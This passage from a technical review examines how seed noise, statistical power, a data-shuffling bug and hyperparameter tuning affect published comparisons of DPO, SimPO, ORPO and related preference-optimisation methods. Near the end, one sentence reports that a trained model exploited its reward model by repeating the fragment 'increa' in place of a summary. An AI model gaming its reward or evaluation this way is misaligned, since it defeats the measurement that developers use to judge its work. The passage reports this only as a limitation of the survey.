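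*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested benchmarks on a narrower range of models. It used public leaderboard results on five standard question sets to check whether a model's plain average score matched the order given by a target preference. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, the average ordered only 54% of pairs correctly for helpfulness, where guessing would give 50%. Learning a separate weight for each question from other models' results raised this to 78%. A reward model supplied the target preferences, so the 78% measures agreement with another automatic judge. With a different reward model, accuracy rose from 48% to 62%. Learning the weights also required results from around 1,000 models on 5,000 questions, though Gutierrez and colleagues estimate that as few as 20 models could be enough if the right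 ones were known in advance.

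## Training the same recipe again: run-to-run noise

The standard errors in the previous section describe a single trained model. But a claim that SimPO beats DPO is about two recipes, and each recipe produces a slightly different model every time someone runs it.

The score from training run $r$ has three parts:

$$s_r = \mu + t_r + e_r$$

Here $\mu$ is the recipe's average over all the runs it could have had, $t_r$ is the chance deviation of this training run from that average, and $e_r$ is the error from the prompts, the decoding and the judge. An error bar over test prompts estimates only the spread of $e_r$. With a million prompts, $e_r$ would almost vanish, but $t_r$ would be as large as before. Estimating the size of $t_r$ requires training again, and averaging over $R$ runs divides its variance by $R$.

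### What a seed changes

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. In preference optimisation it sets the order of the training pairs and the starting values of any added weights, such as LoRA's matrices. In online algorithms it also affects which responses the model samples during training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) varied all of these over three seeds and found that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed. An offline run with full fine-tuning usually adds no weights and generates no text, so the order of the data may be its only source of randomness.

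A single source of randomness is enough to produce most of the run-to-run noise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models from scratch, five for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and their variances added, the combined standard deviation would have been about 0.0105. Training seems to amplify any small early difference, so a second source of randomness adds little.

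### How far the scores move

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, repeated a comparison on AlpacaEval 2. They propose GAPO, a relative of SimPO that gives less weight to a training pair if a small change to the model's weights would sharply reduce the winner's lead. They developed GAPO using seed 42, then trained it and SimPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct with three new seeds and unchanged settings. These are the length-controlled win rates, in per cent:

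| Algorithm | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean ± standard deviation | Development seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 30.44 | 30.88 | 33.01 | 31.44 ± 1.37 | 32.10 |
| GAPO | 33.89 | 34.34 | 35.30 | 34.51 ± 0.72 | 35.70 |

On the raw win rate, SimPO averaged 33.83 ± 1.40 and GAPO 38.19 ± 0.48. The simple formula for 805 prompts gives SimPO's raw score a standard error of 1.7 points, so retraining the model moves the score almost as much as drawing new prompts would. (Some of the 1.40 is probably decoding noise, since each new model also generates new responses.)

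The choice of prompts and the variation between training runs both add error to a published gap. Meng and colleagues found SimPO 3.8 points ahead of DPO on Llama-3-8B, with one reported score for each. Wang's rule puts the standard error from the prompts at about 1.5 points. If both algorithms vary between runs as much as SimPO does on Mistral, training adds a standard error of 1.9 points, and the combined standard error is about 2.4. The gap is then only 1.6 standard errors.

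Both algorithms scored above their new averages on the development seed, and GAPO's 35.70% was higher than any of its three new runs. Selection could explain this, because choosing the best result on one seed favours settings that happened to do well on that seed. In Cho and colleagues' tests of GAPO's own settings, the development score of 38.7% (raw) is the best of four perturbation sizes and also the best of four batch sizes. SimPO's 32.10% may instead be a previously published score, since the paper's DPO and SimPO scores for Llama-3-8B match those of Meng and colleagues to the decimal.

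GAPO's lead over SimPO shrank from 3.6 points on the development seed to 3.1 on the new seeds, but the worst of the new GAPO runs still beat the best SimPO run. This is decent evidence that GAPO beats SimPO on Mistral, though the paper doesn't repeat the runs for its other three models.

A study of supervised fine-tuning found a larger spread. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used LoRA to teach a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training datasets, they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. Its three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a 1,000-question test. The 7.7-point range was larger than every data or recipe effect they had been interpreting, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

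Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe training noise as roughly twice the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points. For 1,000 questions, this must be a 95% margin, equivalent to a standard error of about 1.7 points. The standard deviation across seeds was 4.4 points, about 2.5 times that standard error. This ratio is rough because the standard deviation comes from only three runs, and its 95% interval, as they report it, is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

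The low score also looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation. In that run, 41% of responses lacked the requested answer line, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, and accuracy on logic questions fell from about 55% to 36%. Other measurements varied little. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long. Run-to-run noise therefore depends on what the test measures as well as on the recipe.

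*CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, gives a similar example from preference optimisation. Two KTO runs differed by 2.5 points overall, but scored 35.0% and 41.5% on one group of 200 questions. Two SimPO runs both scored 57.2% overall but differed by 2 points on that group.

Some studies find much less noise. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds for DPO and its own variant, against a gain of about 4 points. A standard deviation estimated from three runs could easily be several times too small, but even then it would be hard to attribute a gain of that size to the seed. Published noise figures differ by a factor of ten, so a researcher can't borrow one from another paper with much confidence.

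### An older problem in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train agents to play games and control simulated robots met this problem earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. Although the groups differed only by chance, a statistical test comparing their average learning curves gave p = 0.0016, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were really the same.

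Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, repeated the exercise with final scores and found a significant difference (p = 0.031) between two sets of five runs of the same algorithm. They then drew many random splits from 42 runs to see how often such false alarms occur. Welch's test, which the next experiment also uses, had a false-alarm rate slightly above the intended 5%, while a bootstrap on five runs had a rate of about 10%. They advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

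In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five algorithms 100 times each on a set of Atari games, where published comparisons mostly used three or five runs. They found that the median score, the usual summary, needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable. Some published comparisons probably ranked the worse algorithm higher. They recommend reporting intervals instead of relying on significance tests, partly because readers tend to take a non-significant result as proof of no difference.

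### Twenty versions of DPO, five runs each

In March 2026, Li published a comparison of DPO with 19 variants. Each algorithm was used to train Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct five times with different seeds, for 100 runs in total. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. The score was the share of 1,319 test problems with the right final answer in the required format, using greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token).

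To compare each variant with DPO, Li used Welch's t-test, which does not assume that the two algorithms are equally noisy. For two sets of $n$ runs with means $\bar x_1, \bar x_2$ and standard deviations $s_1, s_2$, it calculates

$$t = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/n}}, \qquad \nu = (n-1)\,\frac{(s_1^2+s_2^2)^2}{s_1^4+s_2^4}$$

The first quantity, $t$, is the gap measured in standard errors. The second, $\nu$, is the degrees of freedom, which measures how much information the standard deviations are based on. With few runs, the standard deviations are rough estimates and $\nu$ is small, so $t$ must be larger to count as significant.

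DPO averaged 49.76% with a standard deviation of 2.27 points, and ORPO averaged 53.89% with a standard deviation of 0.60 points. The gap of 4.12 points has a standard error of 1.05, so $t$ is 3.9. Almost all of the noise comes from DPO, so there are only 4.6 degrees of freedom ($\nu$), and the p-value is 0.013.

The usual significance threshold for a single test is p < 0.05. If every variant were exactly as good as DPO, 19 independent tests at that threshold would produce at least one false alarm 62% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/19 = 0.0026. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even though the tests here are related because all 19 use the same five DPO runs.

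The table shows eight of the 20 algorithms. Cohen's $d$ is the gap divided by a typical standard deviation between runs, $\sqrt{(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}$. DPOP and AlphaPO are also variants of DPO.

| Algorithm | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Gap to DPO (points) | p | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 | 2.48 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 | 1.88 |
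| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 | 1.53 |
| CPO | 51.43 | 1.57 | +1.67 | 0.219 | 0.85 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.621 | 0.33 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 | −2.04 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 | −5.25 |

The other 12 variants averaged between 45.8% and 52.6%, and none reached even the uncorrected threshold. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO after correction, and it was worse, but it was run with a $\beta$ far below the one its inventors recommend. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a more lenient correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, gives the same result. Li concludes that changes to the loss function bring negligible gains and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

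### What five runs can detect

That conclusion depends on the experiment's power, its chance of detecting a real difference. Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect effects of 1.0 point, or a Cohen's $d$ of 0.8. These effect sizes don't match, because at DPO's standard deviation of 2.27 points, a $d$ of 0.8 is 1.8 points. Five seeds also give far less than 80% power.

The gap between two averages of $n$ runs each has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. A true effect of $d$ standard deviations is therefore $d\sqrt{n/2}$ standard errors, which is 1.26 for $d = 0.8$ and five runs. Five runs per algorithm give at most eight degrees of freedom, and with eight, significance at the 0.05 level requires a measured gap of 2.31 standard errors. A true effect of 1.26 standard errors produces a gap that large only about 20% of the time.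 The corrected threshold of 0.0026 requires a gap of 4.3 standard errors, which reduces the power to about 2%.

The same calculation in reverse gives the minimum detectable effect at 80% power. The values are approximate.

| Runs per algorithm | Smallest d at p < 0.05 | Smallest d at p < 0.0026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

At DPO's level of noise, a $d$ of 2 is a difference of about 4.5 points and a $d$ of 3.5 is about 8. A variant would have needed a true accuracy of nearly 58% to have a good chance of passing the corrected test. Detecting a $d$ of 0.8 would have taken about 26 runs per algorithm without correction and about 50 with it.

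The failure to find a winner rules out only large gains. The uncorrected 95% interval for ORPO's gain over DPO runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points, and correcting for 19 tests widens it to roughly −2 to +10. The estimated gain of 4.12 points is probably too high, because ORPO had the best average of 19 and the best of many noisy results tends to be partly luck. Another variant finished 0.11 points above DPO, and even its uncorrected interval runs from 3.3 points worse to 3.5 points better.

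Colas and colleagues show that a result like this can change with more runs. They compared two versions of a robot-control algorithm with five seeds each, found a sizeable gap, and got p = 0.1. They calculated from the spread of those runs that a test with five seeds each had a 51% chance of missing a true gap of that size. With ten seeds each, the p-value was 0.0037.

Testing each variant against DPO alone also ignores evidence about the whole group. Without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two worst algorithms, the remaining 18 averages have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If those 18 algorithms were equally good, the reported noise between runs would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.1. At face value, the variants differ from one another, although this experiment can't reliably show which ones beat DPO. But the calculation assumes that the five runs of each algorithm were independent,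 and many of the runs apparently were not.

### When different seeds give the same run

Li discovered after the experiments that changing the seed had not changed the order of the training data. The code shuffled the data with DistributedSampler, a PyTorch component that divides examples among processors. DistributedSampler uses its own seed, which is 0 unless the programmer supplies another (PyTorch, *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed*), and Li's code never passed it the run's seed. Full fine-tuning had no other source of randomness, so runs of an offline algorithm with different seeds made identical updates to the model.

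In the main comparison, DPO on the 1.5B model scored exactly 51.18% with seeds 42, 123 and 456. Such agreement can come from a shuffling fault rather than stable training. Li suspects that the same fault affects other studies that train on several processors. A quick check is to start two runs with different seeds and compare their losses over the first few steps, which should differ if the shuffling works.

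The fault also casts doubt on the 100-run experiment. For 12 of the 20 algorithms, the final loss was identical across all five seeds, which Li attributes to the same fault. Identical models that always choose the most probable token should give identical answers, yet every algorithm in the results has a spread in accuracy of at least 0.60 points.

Numerical error in the evaluation is one possible source of run-to-run noise. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Accuracy varied across these combinations because rounding errors depend on the order of operations, and one early difference in a token can change all the text after it. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that switching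 between two 16-bit number formats changed the output on the same hardware.

This explanation fits the main comparison badly, because the same model size scored 51.18% three times in a row there. Li neither explains the spread nor lists the 12 algorithms. If each algorithm's five results come from scoring one training run five times, the standard deviations measure evaluation noise, and each average still depends on the luck of a single run. The p-values would then be weak evidence of how a new training run would score.

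After correcting the fault, Li retrained five algorithms at 1.5B parameters with three working seeds each. The standard deviations below divide by $n-1$, as is usual for a small sample. The published ones divide by $n$, which makes them 18% smaller.

| Algorithm | Accuracy with the fault (%) | Three runs after the correction (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 | 0.72 |
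| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24 | 0.27 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15 | 2.17 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 | 0.75 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 | 2.18 |

The order of the five algorithms stayed the same, but SimPO's original score was higher than in any of its new runs and 4.8 points above their average. DPO's original score was also higher than all three of its new ones. Repeating those runs with the faulty code would have reproduced these lucky scores exactly.

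These 15 runs also weaken the claim that no variant beats DPO. Every IPO run scored at least 52.0% and every DPO run less than 49.6%, and IPO averaged 3.2 points higher. Welch's test gives p ≈ 0.01, close to the threshold of 0.0125 for comparing DPO with the other four algorithms. Three runs each on one model and one arithmetic test are weak evidence for IPO in general. However, IPO also led DPO by a similar margin, 2.6 points, in the larger experiment, where IPO was counted among the variants that made no significant difference.

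## Hyperparameter sweeps: how tuning changes the ranking

Changing a hyperparameter shifts a recipe's average score, often by more than changing the seed moves individual scores around that average. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tried two learning rates for every algorithm they trained, and the better one gave a win rate 5 to 10 points higher. Few of the gaps between algorithms in the previous sections are that large, so a ranking can depend on which settings each algorithm was run with.

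### What the settings do

The DPO loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $h$ measures how far the model has moved towards the winner and away from the loser since training began. Its slope is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$$

The factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ weights the pair. It starts at 0.5 because the model begins as a copy of the reference model, which makes $h$ zero. The weight shrinks as $h$ grows, reaching 0.12 at $h = 2/\beta$, so the pair then has little further influence.

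| β | Value of h at which the weight falls to 0.12 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 200 |
| 0.003 | about 670 |

A small $\beta$ therefore lets training push on each pair for much longer, so the model ends up further from the reference model. The $\beta$ in front of the slope matters less, because Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels any constant factor.

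The learning rate limits how far the weights can move. With the Adam settings that Gorbatovski and colleagues used, one step changes a weight by at most about the learning rate. Their 61,135 training pairs, in batches of 128, make 478 steps per epoch. With a learning rate that declines steadily from a peak of 1e-6 to zero, no weight can move much more than 0.00024 in an epoch. Doubling the learning rate would double this limit, as would adding a second epoch under the same schedule.

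Extra epochs also repeat the same examples, which can make the model worse. When Tsai and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o was 31.7% before training, 33.7% after three epochs and 24.0% after ten.

A high learning rate and a low $\beta$ both increase drift, so they partly substitute for each other. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted each run's score against the learning rate divided by $\beta$, and each algorithm's curve looked much the same for two sizes of Llama. Algorithms with a reference model were generally less likely to deteriorate at extreme ratios.

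SimPO weights each pair by $\sigma(\gamma - \beta g)$, where $\gamma$ is the margin and $g = a(y_w) - a(y_l)$ is the winner's lead in average log-probability per token. The weight falls as the lead grows, and equals one half when $g = \gamma/\beta$. The ratio $\gamma/\beta$ therefore sets the lead around which training eases off, and $\beta$ controls how abruptly it does so.

### Best performance and expected performance

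Papers usually report the score of the best setting found in a search. A researcher who has the budget for only three runs needs to know what score the best of three will reach on average.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, derived this number for random search. Let $V$ be the validation score of a randomly chosen setting. The best of $n$ independent tries is at most $v$ only if all $n$ scores are, which has probability $P(V \le v)^n$. The expected best score is therefore

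$$\mathbb{E}[V^*_n] = \sum_v v\,\big[P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\big]$$

A search that a researcher has already run provides an estimate of these probabilities. If it produced $B$ scores, sorted from $v_{(1)}$ up to $v_{(B)}$, the estimate is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{B} v_{(j)}\left[\Big(\frac{j}{B}\Big)^n - \Big(\frac{j-1}{B}\Big)^n\right]$$

The formula requires no extra training. Dodge and colleagues applied it to 50 random settings each of logistic regression and a small neural network, both classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than about 10 tries, and the network did with more, so either could be called the better method depending on the budget.

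Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average. It behaves as if the search could draw the same setting twice, which wastes tries. Their unbiased version averages the best score over every possible group of $n$ different settings:

$$\sum_{j=n}^{B} v_{(j)}\,\frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}$$

The fraction is the share of groups in which $v_{(j)}$ is the highest score.

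Suppose algorithm A scores 10, 12, 14, 18 and 30 at five settings, and algorithm B scores 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24. A's best score is higher than all of B's, but its other four are lower than all of B's.

| Settings tried | A, unbiased | B, unbiased | A, original formula | B, original formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 22.0 | 16.8 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 20.5 | 22.8 |
| 3 | 24.8 | 23.5 | 22.8 | 23.2 |
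| 5 | 30.0 | 24.0 | 25.7 | 23.6 |

B is the better choice with one or two tries, and A is better with three or more. With three tries, the original formula still ranks B higher because it underestimates A by two points and B by only 0.3.

Tang and colleagues found the same kind of error in simulations based on real experiments. With 25 settings per model, the original formula ranked two text classifiers in the wrong order for budgets of 20 to 25 tries. They also found that 95% bootstrap intervals for the expected best score contained the true value only about 70% of the time once the budget reached 20 tries.

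### Near-ties at the top

Ahrabian and colleagues designed their sweep around this distinction. They trained Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, and tested it on prompts from a different collection. Besides DPO and SimPO, they tested a length-normalised DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of its response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\rho(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\rho(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

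Length-normalised DPO is SimPO with a different margin for each pair. Instead of SimPO's constant $\gamma$, the margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the winner's and loser's average log-probability per token under the reference model. The model must therefore improve on the reference model's preference for the winner, however strong that preference was.

At their best settings, the three algorithms performed almost equally well. DPO's average reward was 1.6, and the other two came within about 0.05 of it. In direct comparisons of the best models, SimPO won on 51.1% of prompts and DPO on 47.5%. The clearest difference was in length. SimPO's responses were 23% shorter than DPO's, and those of length-normalised DPO were 16% shorter.

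The comparison changed when each algorithm used its 75th-percentile setting, the one that beats three quarters of its runs. DPO then won only 44.3% of prompts against SimPO. A small budget can realistically reach this setting, because the best of $n$ random tries lands on average at the $n/(n+1)$ point of the distribution, which is the 75th percentile for three tries. Ahrabian and colleagues call DPO's decline sharp and recommend starting with SimPO, with $\beta$ of 1.0 or 1.5 and $\gamma$ near 1.2.

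However, how robust an algorithm looks depends on the range of settings in its grid. The DPO grid varied $\beta$ fifty-fold, from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas the SimPO grid varied it only from 1.0 to 2.5. Many DPO runs barely improved on the SFT model, as one would expect at a $\beta$ of 0.3 or 0.5. A DPO grid without those values would have had a better 75th percentile. The result is good evidence that DPO users should not set $\beta$ too high, but weaker evidence that DPO is harder to tune.

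For Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues report each algorithm's best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the average of its top three settings, which allows a similar comparison.

| Algorithm | Best setting (%) | Average of top three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 28.25 | 25.67 |
| IPO | 28.18 | 27.07 |
| SimPO | 27.65 | 26.99 |
| DPO | 26.82 | 26.16 |

ORPO ranks first when the algorithms are compared by their best setting and last when they are compared by their top three. Its second and third settings averaged 24.4%, nearly four points below its best, so a user with a coarser grid could easily have missed the peak. All the gaps in both columns are small enough to be noise, so the table is better evidence that the order changes easily than that any one algorithm is best.

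### Seventeen algorithms with the same number of tries

Spangher and colleagues repeated their 27-setting search on each of three tasks. All algorithms shared two of the three hyperparameters, the learning rate (1e-7, 1e-6 or 1e-5) and the weight of a penalty for moving away from the SFT model (0.05, 0.1 or 0.3). The third was specific to each algorithm, and they chose it after talking to the method's developers. They used the reward and a measure of overlap with human-written text to pick the best runs for the 7B judge to evaluate.

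The table gives win rates over the SFT model for some of the algorithms. REINFORCE is an old reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of each sampled response according to its reward. The version with a baseline first subtracts the expected reward from the actual reward. Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several responses.

| Algorithm | Reddit summaries (%) | Helpfulness and harmlessness (%) |
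|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| Deep Q-networks | 35 | 42 |

Spangher and colleagues name IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning as consistent leaders. The table supports this for DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE with a baseline, but IPO was no better than the SFT model on the second task, and best-of-N cloning did ten points worse there than on summaries. With 200 prompts and an error-prone judge, the results can't reliably rank the leaders against each other, though the leaders surely do better than deep Q-networks.

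Low learning rates did best. About two thirds of the published best settings use 1e-7, the lowest value in the grid, and none uses 1e-5. (Several use 5e-7, which the description of the grid doesn't mention.) The best learning rate for most of these algorithms may be below 1e-7, so the sweep did not establish it, and some algorithms might have gained more than others from a lower rate.

Equal grids also don't guarantee equal treatment. The PPO grid varied the sampling temperature but not the clipping range or the batch size. For DPO, Spangher and colleagues tried a "β" of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and 0 scored best on both versions of the summarisation task. In the standard DPO loss, a $\beta$ of 0 would stop all learning because the loss would always equal $\log 2$. Their $\beta$ must be a different quantity, probably an additional penalty, so readers can't reuse the value in other DPO code. They also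 ran DPO online, so its score may not apply to the offline version.

The survey is also limited by its small model and by reward models that training could exploit. One model answered a request for a summary by repeating the fragment "increa" until it ran out of space. Spangher and colleagues also acknowledge that a single algorithm, tuned more thoroughly, might beat anything in their survey.

### Adding a setting that was missing

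A grid can only include hyperparameters that the loss has. The comparison term in ORPO has no $\beta$, and neither does ASFT, a related method that scores the two responses separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one to both. They also moved the imitation term into a separate SFT stage. With $o(y) = \log\frac{\bar p(y)}{1-\bar p(y)}$ for the log-odds of a response, where $\bar p$ is its probability per token, the new losses are

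$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}^{\beta} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[o(y_w) - o(y_l)]\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}^{\beta} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,o(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\beta\,o(y_l)\big)$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ restores the original comparison terms. Gorbatovski and colleagues started from the best learning rate at $\beta = 1$ and measured what tuning $\beta$ added.

| Algorithm | Gain on Reddit summaries, 3B model (points) | Gain on AlpacaEval 2, 8B model (points) |
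|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 7.0 | 3.46 |
| ASFT | 43.4 | 8.27 |

After tuning, ASFT won 87.2% of the summary comparisons, so before tuning it must have won about 44%, compared with 35.6% for the SFT model. A researcher who tested only the original ASFT would have concluded that it hardly works, but changing $\beta$ brings it within about five points of the other algorithms. The best $\beta$ on that task was 0.001, a thousandth of the value implicit in the original loss.

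The gradient of the loss may explain this. At $\beta = 1$, the ASFT loss simplifies to $-\log\bar p(y_w) - \log(1-\bar p(y_l))$. The first term, which raises the winner's probability, is the same as in supervised fine-tuning. The second term lowers the loser's probability, and its gradient has a weight of $\bar p(y_l)/(1-\bar p(y_l))$, which is 1 when the loser's probability per token is 0.5 but only 0.11 when it is 0.1. As the loser becomes unlikely, the method therefore approaches supervised fine-tuning on the winner. A very small $\beta$ keeps both terms active.

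The new setting also changed ORPO's position relative to DPO. ORPO's best AlpacaEval 2 score was 28.3%, above DPO's 26.8%. Subtracting the 3.46-point gain leaves ORPO at 24.8%, below DPO. Neither gap is much larger than the noise, but a paper that reported only one of these comparisons would have ranked ORPO above or below DPO depending on a parameter that the original ORPO did not include.

These sweeps took a lot of compute, and all the experiments in the paper together used about 651 GPU-days (15,600 A100-hours). The grids also differed in size. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO and IPO each had 18 settings because the lowest learning rate looked unpromising and was dropped. SimPO had seven, all with the same learning rate and the same ratio of $\gamma$ to $\beta$.

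### SimPO with a margin of 5 nats per token

In Li's comparison of 20 algorithms, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. Li ran SimPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, so $\gamma/\beta$ was 5 nats (natural-log units) per token. A lead of that size means that the winner's average probability per token is $e^5$, or about 148, times the loser's. Since no probability exceeds 1, the loser's would have to be below 0.7%.

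Other researchers chose ratios far below this. The last two columns of the table show a pair's weight when the winner has no lead and when it leads by 1 nat per token, which is already a large margin.

| Experiment | β | γ | γ/β | Weight with no lead | Weight at a lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, best on Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, best on Mistral 7B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
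| Ahrabian and colleagues, recommended | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, best on Qwen 2.5 7B (mathematics) | 20 | 16 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Li | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the ratio of 0.5 to SimPO's inventors, Meng and colleagues. Ahrabian and colleagues' grid covers ratios from 0.2 to 1.6. With Li's values, a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin keeps 96% of its initial weight. Training therefore gives learned pairs almost as much weight as unlearned ones, and no reference model limits the drift.

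The cause was the value of $\beta$; $\gamma$ was normal. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. In IPO, this sets the target for $h$ to $1/(2\beta) = 5$ nats over the whole response. In SimPO, it led to a threshold of 5 nats per token, which for a 150-token response is 150 times IPO's target.

Li defends the settings as each method's published defaults, which many practitioners would use. That doesn't hold for SimPO, whose inventors recommend a $\beta$ at least twenty times higher than Li's. Li also argues that tuning is unlikely to change the overall conclusion, since no variant beat DPO significantly. But the experiment had too little statistical power to rule out sizeable gains, and its result doesn't show whether SimPO did worse because of its settings.

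The mathematics experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues are a better test because they used the same family of models and included the same arithmetic benchmark, GSM8K. The researchers searched up to 264 combinations for SimPO and 24 for DPO on Qwen 2.5 7B. SimPO scored 78.9% on GSM8K and DPO 83.0%, and DPO led by an average of 1.3 points over six mathematics tests. SimPO seems somewhat weaker than DPO for this kind of task, but the gap is about a third of the one Li found. The comparison is only approximate because the models were larger and the training data different.

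The ratio can't be the whole explanation either, because SimPO came first with the same settings in Li's 7B experiment. One SimPO run at 1.5B took 14 minutes, so five runs at a $\beta$ of 2 would test the explanation directly for less than 4 dollars at Li's prices, plus evaluation.

### Tuned newcomers and the luck of the best score

Ahrabian and colleagues describe a common practice of comparing the best version of a new method, found by grid search, with a baseline at fixed default settings. This favours the new method because tuning finds better settings and because choosing the highest of many noisy scores also selects for luck.

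The size of the luck is easy to estimate. Suppose that a researcher tries $n$ settings, that each score has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the settings' true scores are spread around their mean with standard deviation $s$. If both are normally distributed, the winning score is too high on average by

$$m_n\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The table uses a $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, close to the spread that Cho and colleagues found when they retrained SimPO.

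| Settings tried | $m_n$ | Inflation if all settings are equally good (points) | Inflation if true scores have a spread of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 48 | 2.23 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The best of 27 equally good settings will look about 3 points better than it is. When the settings really differ, noise is less likely to decide the winner.

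If two identical algorithms have settings with a true spread of 3 points, and one gets 27 tries while the other gets a single random setting, the tuned copy will appear to win by $2.0\sqrt{3^2+1.5^2} = 6.7$ points. Of these, 5.4 come from better settings and 1.3 from luck. The advantage is normally smaller in practice because a sensible default is usually better than a random setting, but it could still easily exceed the gains reported for new preference optimisation methods.

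Searching hyperparameters for both algorithms removes most of the problem. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, SimPO's larger search (48 settings against 12) would account for about 0.9 points of its 3.8-point lead over DPO if all settings were equally good and equally noisy. That is too little to explain the lead, but together with the noise already described, it further weakens the case that SimPO is better.

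Testing the winning model on new prompts removes luck in the evaluation but not luck in training, because the selected model really is better than those its recipe usually produces. Removing luck in training requires training again with the winning setting. Spangher and colleagues chose their runs by other measures, so their win rates avoid part of the luck in the evaluation. Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the learning rate for each $\beta$ by the same AlpacaEval 2 score they report, so their best scores are probably a little high for every algorithm.

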